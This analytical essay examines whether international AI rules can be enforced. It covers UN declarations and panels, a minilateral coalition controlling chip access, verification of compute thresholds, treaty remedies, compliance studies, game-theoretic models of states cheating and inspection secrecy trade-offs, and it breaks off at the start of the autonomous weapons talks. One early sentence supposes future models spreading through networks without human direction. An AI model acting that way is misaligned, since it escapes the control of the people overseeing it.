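# Enforcing international AI agreements: the limits of UN-based governance and the case for a small coalition of compute-holding states

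## What does it mean for an agreement on AI to be enforceable?

International AI governance consists of the agreements and institutions states use to try to influence how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. So far, states have mostly produced declarations, principles and forums for discussion, and a state that ignores them loses little. Some analysts therefore ask whether enforceable rules could come from outside the United Nations (UN).

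One claim is that UN-based processes struggle to produce enforceable commitments on AI. A second is that the few states that control advanced AI chips and the data centres that house them could agree on rules among themselves, enforce them by granting or withholding access to the hardware, and extend them to other states later. The first claim could be true without the second, since a small group of states may be no better than the UN at making enforceable rules.

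The first claim has some support from inside the UN. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a summit in Geneva in July that agreement among the UN's 193 member states is "almost impossible". Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, reviews the existing principles, resolutions, summits and regional laws and finds that each has limited scope, exclusive membership, no enforcement mechanism, or some combination of these. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, still thinks the organisation could become a springboard for enforceable law. United Nations Foundation's *AI Governance* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation that member states negotiated in 2024, proves that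 consensus on AI is possible. Baerbock's and the Foundation's views conflict less than they seem to, because states can agree on a text without anyone being able to enforce it. Timing may also be an obstacle. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and if that is right, a small group could be just as stuck.

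The second claim starts from the fact that advanced semiconductors, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes. Many other countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control.

States want agreements because some risks from AI cross borders, and no government can shut them out by supervising its own companies well. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can travel anywhere, whichever country the model came from. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives that example, along with computer viruses and future models that might spread through networks without human direction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state which takes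 care alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other states' systems. The other states are then free riders, who benefit from its restraint without restraining themselves. People voiced such worries more strongly in 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of several rival companies backed the idea without supplying details.

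Other cross-border harms are quite different. Oweke's examples include cancer-detection software that is trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnoses patients elsewhere, and opaque systems that could lead European border authorities to send asylum seekers back into danger. Rules on the largest models would probably do little about these harms, because the software need not be large.

### Large groups and small ones

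A multilateral agreement, such as one negotiated at the UN, is open to all or most states. A minilateral coalition is a small group of states that agree on rules among themselves, chosen because they can solve a problem together. A treaty among four states can be as legally binding as one among 190.

A group's size matters more for how it makes decisions. Under a consensus rule, states need not vote in favour of a decision, but any one of them can block it by objecting. International law does not require consensus. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a conference can adopt the text of a treaty by two thirds of the states present and voting. But a state takes on a treaty's duties by consenting to them, through ratification or an equivalent step, so a majority that outvotes a reluctant state on the wording may still leave it outside the treaty.

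The two forms also overlap. Some UN treaties have optional protocols, which let willing parties accept further duties that the rest have declined. The *Treaty Reference Guide* calls the result a "two-tier system". A treaty negotiated by a handful of states can also provide for accession, which lets states that took no part in the talks join later. Accession is the most direct legal route by which a small group's rules could spread.

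### A promise, a duty, a check and a response

Suppose a state promises that no training run above a set compute threshold will take place on its territory without a safety assessment. In a training run, a model learns from large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power of advanced AI chips, usually housed in data centres, and a compute threshold is the number of training calculations above which rules apply. The safety assessment might test whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon.

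So far the state has only made a commitment, perhaps in a speech by its head of government at a summit. The commitment may also require very little. If the threshold is so high that no company in the country plans a training run of that size, the state will keep its promise without changing anything. Such a promise lacks what political scientists call depth, the extent to which an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with a shallow promise is poor evidence that the promise works.

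A binding commitment is a promise that creates a duty under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. A text is a treaty if its parties intend it to create legal rights and duties, and its title matters little. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the Rio Declaration of 1992 records aspirations.

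Courts also look for an intention to be bound. Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) collects the case law for the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a declaration tracing a boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria bound Nigeria. In 2018, in a dispute over Bolivia's access to the Pacific, the same court described remarks as politically significant but found no legal duty. According to Forteau, a single international obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty. Nineteen delegations objected to the phrase "non-legally binding agreement", chiefly because states avoid the word "agreement" when they do not mean to be bound. The Commission is still working on the subject. In June, Fife's *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026)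 introduced five draft conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee had adopted only provisionally.

If the promise about training runs is a treaty duty, the state can keep it only by constraining private companies, normally through domestic law, because they carry out most of the large training runs. The state remains bound even if its parliament fails to pass that law, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it, with a narrow exception, from using its internal law as an excuse. This legal duty does not guarantee that anyone would notice a breach.

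Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it promised. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, divide it into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared large uses of compute are what the state claims, and confirming that there are no large undeclared ones. In the example, the state would report each run above the threshold and hand over the assessment. Inspectors would need grounds for believing that the model tested was the one the run produced. They would also have to account for the use of every known large data centre and look for hidden ones, because a state could submit a sound assessment of one model while training another at an undeclared site.

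Verifying compliance with an AI agreement is harder than counting missiles in silos. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, and companies guard their models and code closely. Baker and colleagues examine tools including security features built into the chips, devices attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. They expect the technical tools to remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. They describe the human ones as available sooner, though it is unclear how well they work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating as the main threat. A treaty can, however, make refusal to cooperate a violation in its own right, so that a state breaks the rules by barring inspectors from a building, whatever is inside.

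Enforcement means penalizing a party that verification has found to be breaking a commitment, or withholding a benefit from it. In nuclear non-proliferation, verification and enforcement are the responsibility of different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are complying and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Even if the agency establishes that something is wrong, a penalty may not follow, because it depends on governments that have their own reasons to act or not.

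If the company in the training-run example skips the assessment and its own government fines it, the government is keeping its promise. Enforcement is harder when the government itself ignored the violation or ordered the run, because other states would then have to act against it, such as by suspending trade privileges or refusing to supply more chips. Some proposed chips would combine checking and punishing by detecting unauthorised work and refusing to run it. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

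A commitment is enforceable, in the sense that matters for both claims, when others can detect a breach and penalize it. A legal duty is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. A state could break a ratified treaty on training runs without being caught or punished if the treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties. A non-binding understanding among chip exporters, meanwhile, could deny a cheating state the chips for its next data centre. Legal form still helps, because it settles what a state owes and leaves less room for excuses.

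### Why compute is a possible object of rules

A rule on AI needs a concrete target to be enforceable. The technical inputs to a model are data, algorithms and compute. Compute has become more important because the performance of a given type of model tends to improve predictably as developers use more compute. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and early 2023. The price-performance of the chips doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips and running them together. Baker and colleagues count AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they estimate that the most advanced projects of early 2025 used close to the hundreds of thousands.

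Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can hold decimals. A threshold in FLOP refers to the total over a whole training run, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run.

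Suppose, in round numbers, that a rule sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and that each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and works at 40 per cent of it. Ten thousand chips would cross the threshold in about 29 days, a thousand in about 290 days, and a hundred in almost eight years. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore tell which runs are practicable there without knowing anything about the software. This makes it easy to turn a rule written in FLOP into a rule about buildings and hardware.

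Software is hard to control because once someone has published an algorithm or a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. A chip does one job at a time, whoever holds it can switch it off, and a large collection of chips needs a big building with heavy power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern: it is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Because compute is excludable, a group of states could also make access to it a club good, which members share and can withhold from outsiders.

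The same contrast explains why the example concerns training. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it, and thieves or careless owners can spread copies widely. A government that waits until a model is in use may be unable to find the computers running it. Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Narrow systems built with little compute, including some military ones, can be harmful and would fall below any threshold aimed at the largest training runs. Compliance with a technical rule also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. An inspector can confirm that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing whether that was the right limit.

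The supply chain for AI chips begins with design, led by the American company Nvidia. Specialised factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, then make the chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The processor is packaged with fast memory, and the finished chips are tested and sent to data centres. Many of these belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing time. A step is a chokepoint when so few firms can perform it that their governments can cut others off. A compute-holding state is one that hosts large AI data centres or controls a step in making advanced chips that others cannot easily replace, so a country can qualify without training a leading model. How much leverage each step gives, and for how long, is disputed.

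Governments already use some of this leverage through export controls, national laws that require a licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or services abroad. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A government can impose such controls on a country that may have promised nothing, so they enforce an agreement only when the licence depends on whether the buyer keeps its commitments. The state in the example would promise its safety assessments, inspectors would check, and it would receive the chips for its next data centre only if it had complied. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial benefit, since exporters who could confirm how a buyer uses its chips would have less need to refuse whole countries.

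## Why are agreements between states hard to enforce?

Few treaties set out in advance a penalty as specific as cutting off chip exports to a state that skips the safety assessments it promised. When a state violates a treaty, the other parties usually have to rely on the general law of treaties, courts or the UN Security Council, and these often need the cooperation of states that would prefer not to act.

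### What the law allows after a breach

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* entitles parties to stop performing a treaty when another party commits a "material breach", meaning a repudiation that the law does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state may suspend or end it. If the treaty has more parties, the others can end it, for the offender alone or for everyone, only if they are unanimous. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without asking the rest. Any party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret weapons programme could under a disarmament treaty.

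A limit on training runs would probably fall under the rule for disarmament treaties, which lets all the other parties suspend their obligations when one commits a serious breach, because one state's secret run could leave all the others behind. But suspending the agreement would allow them to start the same runs it was meant to prevent. Suspension is more useful when a treaty requires states to provide each other with something, such as chips or market access, because the injured state can withhold it from the offender and keep supplying the rest.

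The default procedure is also slow. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. A month-long training run would finish well before that period ended. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, and after 12 months without one, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. States can write faster procedures into a treaty if they foresee the problem.

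An injured state can also take countermeasures. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it may temporarily withhold something it owes the offender, even under a different agreement, to bring the offender back into compliance. The response must be proportionate and may not involve force. No court has to approve it first, which makes it quicker than most alternatives, but it is of little use to a state that has little to withhold.

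The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in a treaty, in a standing declaration or for the particular case. A state that wins can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. The United States vetoed such a request in 1986, after losing a case to Nicaragua. The Council can also impose binding sanctions, subject to the same veto. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could block action against itself or a state it chose to protect.

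A state that can leave a treaty may not need to break it. Many treaties have withdrawal clauses. Even without one, a state can withdraw on at least 12 months' notice if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. HCSS (2024), a Dutch research institute, notes that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights, in 2020. A state planning a very large training run could likewise give notice, wait until its withdrawal took effect, and then begin the run lawfully. But if a treaty banned withdrawal, some governments would refuse to join.

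### Do states need the threat of punishment?

Weak remedies would matter less if states seldom meant to cheat. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and consult many departments before signing. Afterwards, following the rule saves officials from recalculating its costs and benefits, and an official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Military and economic sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them.

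Political scientists of the managerial school attribute most non-compliance to ambiguous treaty language, governments that lack the capacity to carry out their promises, and social or economic changes those governments could not control. They recommend better ways of settling disputes, money and technical help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could measure how often states comply with agreements, and they don't claim to have done so. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They also distinguish compliance from success, since members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

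Other members of the school did treat good compliance as a finding, and concluded from it that enforcement matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected to that conclusion. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in a district that has cut rehearsals with orchestras in one that has not. Both make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, so a good record without enforcement may only mean that governments avoid promises that would need it.

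Past agreements offer fairly persuasive evidence that deeper commitments need stronger penalties. Several well-known agreements required little change. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II let total nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, commitments deepened and penalties became stronger. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When states set up the World Trade Organization, they made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

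However, some deep agreements had no formal enforcement. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and a later treaty, START, cut nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that nobody can judge the depth of these agreements against the plans of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. This reply is reasonable for START but weaker for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. Depth is also hard to measure because doing so requires guessing what states would have done without the treaty.

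The managerial school's three causes of noncompliance do not explain every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution, has clear wording that no party has disputed, and its parties had enough time to adapt. Parties with more political capacity did not comply better. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left terms such as "naval base" undefined, and some disputes over Pacific fortifications arose from that ambiguity. But Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which advice or financial aid would probably not have prevented.

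States would probably violate an AI agreement both by accident and on purpose. Governments could honestly disagree about whether further training of a finished model counts towards a compute threshold, and some would lack staff able to judge a safety assessment. Clearer rules and technical help would help in those cases, but they would do little about a government that spends billions of dollars hiding a training run.

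### What researchers have measured

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pools the existing research on whether treaties work. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases. They found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and they combined the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies looked at outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error.

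Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and a few treaties seem to have done harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the researchers associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

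*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that in the five fields outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. That fits Downs and colleagues better than the managerial school, which expects openness to produce much of the compliance. But effects were larger when measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Negotiating and signing may therefore influence governments more than the legal duty does, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect.

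The finding on enforcement is an association. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case that intention, rather than the penalties, could explain the better results. The comparison also probably rests on few treaties, since both sides of the compliance debate agree that strongly enforced ones are rare. A Z-statistic reflects the precision of an estimate as well as its size, so a high one does not necessarily mean a large benefit. A treaty can also lack a measurable effect because nobody has studied it well enough, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge for some treaties. An association therefore cannot support their conclusion that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

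The study also leaves out treaties between two countries, including the American-Soviet arms agreements, which are among the closest precedents for an AI deal between the United States and China.

### Cheating in a repeated game

Game theorists often use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why punishment matters and how quickly it has to come. Suppose two states have agreed to limit their training runs, and each state decides every round whether to keep the agreement or cheat. The numbers below are their payoffs, with the first state's listed first.

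| | Second state keeps the agreement | Second state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First state keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two states play only once, each does better by cheating. Cheating earns a state 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although each could have had 3 if both had complied.

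If they expect to keep playing, a cheater has something to lose. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until it catches the other cheating, and from then on cheats in every round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. A state with a δ of 0.9 values 10 points next round as much as 9 today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

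Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

A state does at least as well by keeping the agreement as by cheating if δ, the weight it gives to future payoffs, is 0.5 or more. States with a lower δ will cheat even though they know punishment will follow.

This assumes the other state discovers the cheating after one round. If the cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the cheater collects 5 four times before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. However many rounds detection takes, a payoff at the time punishment starts must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

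Imperfect inspections can be enough. If inspectors have a fixed chance of catching the cheater in each round, that chance must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ measures how patient the states are. More patient states can manage with worse inspections, since inspectors need to catch the cheater one time in four when δ is 0.8 but one time in nine when it is 0.9.

Downs and colleagues did a similar calculation for two countries whose tariffs would be 100 per cent without an agreement, using a discount factor of 0.95. A promise to cut tariffs by 5 per cent held if a violation led to two rounds of punishment. Deeper cuts needed longer punishment, and even if punishment lasted forever, the countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions they chose, but in general deeper promises make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier penalties.

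In all these calculations, the injured state punishes the cheater even though doing so also harms itself. In practice, governments sometimes know about a violation and do not respond. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that domestic politics held the United States back from responding to Japanese naval violations that its officials knew of or suspected. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. NIPP is not a neutral source, but the incentive it describes is plausible, since a government that has spent years negotiating an agreement may not want to be the one that ends it.

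### When cheating could settle the race

The example also assumes that punishment hurts as much after successful cheating as before, which may be wrong for AI. Suppose a government expects the first state to build systems able to do most AI research to gain a permanent lead. If that government cheats and builds such systems first, its rival can still abandon the agreement and race, but may no longer be able to catch up.

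In the game, this means the cheater's payoff during punishment is higher than 1. With detection after one round, a punishment payoff of 2 raises the minimum discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the cheating also stays hidden for four rounds, the minimum is about 0.9. Once the punishment payoff reaches 3, the cheater does as well under punishment as it did under the agreement, and no discount factor below 1 would deter it. A coalition's threat to cut off chips would likewise be weaker if the cheater already had the chips and models it needed.

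Whether AI could give any state such a lead is disputed, but the expectation that it could would be enough to weaken an agreement. Fear that a rival expects such a lead could also weaken it, because a government that never wanted to race might still cheat if it thought the other side was about to.

In theory, states can reach an agreement even when the gain from cheating would be large. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that may arm and another that monitors it. In this model, if monitoring can be perfect and reveals nothing else of military value, the two can always reach a deal, however decisive the new weapon would be. If the first state starts to arm, the second notices at once and responds just as it would have without a deal. The cheater therefore gets no head start, and while the deal holds, both sides save the cost of an arms race.

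This shows that agreement is possible even when a technology is decisive, but only under demanding assumptions. The second state must be able to respond as quickly as if it had never signed. A state that had cancelled its data centres to comply could not build them in a week. Coe and Vaynman find, as the game suggests, that when monitoring is imperfect, the faster cheating could succeed and the more it would change the balance of power, the more closely states need to watch each other.

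### Inspections can give away secrets

Closer monitoring can make the monitored state less secure, because inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

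Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example of why agreements between states are hard to enforce. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that concealed the programmes. That agency also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

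Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Checking armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have exposed how depleted its military stocks were. Aircraft were especially hard to control because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

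The INF negotiations show that states can sometimes agree on inspections despite the risk to military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed regular access to only one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. It also helped that the Soviet leadership had decided its generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect real military strength.

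The cases Coe and Vaynman studied come from a wide range of periods, and the arms races in them make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, that figure does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused, and the cases cannot show how often other obstacles would have prevented a deal anyway.

Coe and Vaynman's argument also applies well to AI, which they do not discuss. A large data centre, like a battleship under construction, is hard to hide and slow to build. Its computations are more like the output of an interwar aircraft factory, since the same chips can run a shopping website or train a model for military use. States might therefore be able to check a limit on the number or size of large data centres mainly with satellites and spies, but they would probably need access inside the data centres to check what the chips are doing.

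An inspector inside a data centre could learn how its power and cooling work, which would help anyone who wanted to sabotage it. Records of what the chips had run might reveal unrelated military or intelligence projects. A rival could learn from training code how to get better results from the hardware it already has.

Model weights are the most sensitive information an inspector could see. Anyone who copies them has the model and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas an inspector who has seen a missile still has to build one. Monitoring could therefore spread the capability that the agreement was supposed to limit. A government with no forbidden training run to hide might refuse inspections for this reason alone, and the other side could easily mistake the refusal for evidence of a violation, as Washington did with Iraq.

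The risk of inspecting a data centre depends partly on who runs it. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites that civilian firms own, in countries where a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see, than at government sites in closed states. Many large AI data centres belong to companies, which should lower the risk, but a commercial site may also be used for government work.

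A broader rule can reduce the need for inspections. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. The AI equivalent would be a cap on all large clusters of chips, whatever their purpose. This would be easier to check, but it would also stop medical research and ordinary business computing on those clusters. States face the same dilemma with technology in general, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), because they want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

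The alternative is to allow inspection but limit what it reveals to the other side. As with the INF sensor, a device might report only that a training run had stayed below the threshold and reveal nothing about the weights or code. Engineers would have to be able to build such a device, and both governments would have to trust it. A neutral inspectorate could also examine everything and tell the other side only whether the state was complying. But a government would have to believe that its rivals had not recruited any of the inspectors, and after what happened in Iraq it would have good reason to doubt that.

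## What have the UN and other multilateral bodies agreed on AI, and does any of it bind?

The UN's agreements on AI consist of principles, a scientific panel and a series of meetings. None of them creates a new legal duty for states or would send inspectors into data centres. Outside the UN, the Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI with wide exemptions. States have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

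### The resolutions of 2024 and the Global Digital Compact

Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the United Nations Foundation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that UN discussion of AI began in 2013, when an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council warned about autonomous weapons. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted ethical principles for AI.

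The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted two broad resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States drafted the first, adopted in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, in which members called on each other to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China drafted the second, adopted in July, on helping poorer states build up their own AI capacity. Both were adopted without a vote, so neither government tried to stop the other's text.

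The Assembly can bind its members on internal matters such as the UN budget, but its resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations. A government that uses AI for abusive surveillance may be violating a human rights treaty, but it would be violating that treaty with or without the resolution.

Two more resolutions followed in December 2024, this time on military AI, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). One provided for two days of talks on autonomous weapons in New York. The other told the Secretary-General to ask governments for their views on other military uses of AI. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states when he asked about autonomous weapons. The resolutions gave firm tasks only to the UN itself.

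In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on how to govern it. The promise had no legal force, but members kept it in 2025, when the General Assembly adopted terms for both, again without a vote. The promise was fairly easy to keep because it didn't require any government to change how it or its companies used AI.

### The panel, the Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

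Early in 2026, the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and it issued a preliminary report that July. According to Bruun and colleagues, its reports should inform policy without prescribing it, and they cover only non-military uses. Governments therefore have no obligation to act on the findings, even if they accept them all.

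The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the same month. Governments and other interested groups use it to compare approaches and discuss cooperation, but it cannot make rules. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never contributed to a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. He presumably meant specialised meetings, because all of them could take part when the General Assembly adopted its resolutions.

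On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the summit, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to the news agency dpa-AFX. He wants the framework in place within a year. Under it, independent experts would test advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents to each other. National rules would remain different but become easier to compare.

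Even if governments accept the proposal, it may not bind them. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. He described it as a structure in which countries could build their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and the hosts' closing statement was a political appeal. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the idea.

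Some speakers wanted more. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that an AI company should pay if its software agent hacks a bank in her country, and that her government should be able to switch off a system it has bought. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed. Macron's proposal would amount to enforcement, but it depends on the governments that control the markets and would not require a UN framework.

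Summits outside the UN have produced similar texts. In February 2026, 86 countries signed a statement in Delhi that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Its projects include a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks, which Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) describes as voluntary and non-binding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and hoped states would build on them with binding ones. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the statement placed no demands on AI companies.

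### The Council of Europe's treaty

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, completed the first binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe can also join. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature that September. Parties must ensure that AI systems used by public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Among other things, they must assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm their rights.

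The treaty exempts much of what a limit on advanced AI would need to cover. It does not apply to national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with people's rights. Training a very large model would probably be exempt as research and development, however dangerous the model might turn out to be. Each government can also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies or take other measures to the same end.

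The treaty relies mainly on its parties to monitor compliance. Each must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then at intervals. Each must also have an independent body at home to oversee compliance. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the treaty provides no international inspectors and no penalties. If parties disagree about what it requires, they seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means.

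The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it by mid-2025. A state that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's provisions. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but the current administration rejects global governance of AI, so American ratification looks unlikely.

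### How the autonomous weapons talks began

The talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running attempt to agree on international rules for a use of AI. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what a weapon will strike, or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, but AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

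States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and the parties decide by consensus.

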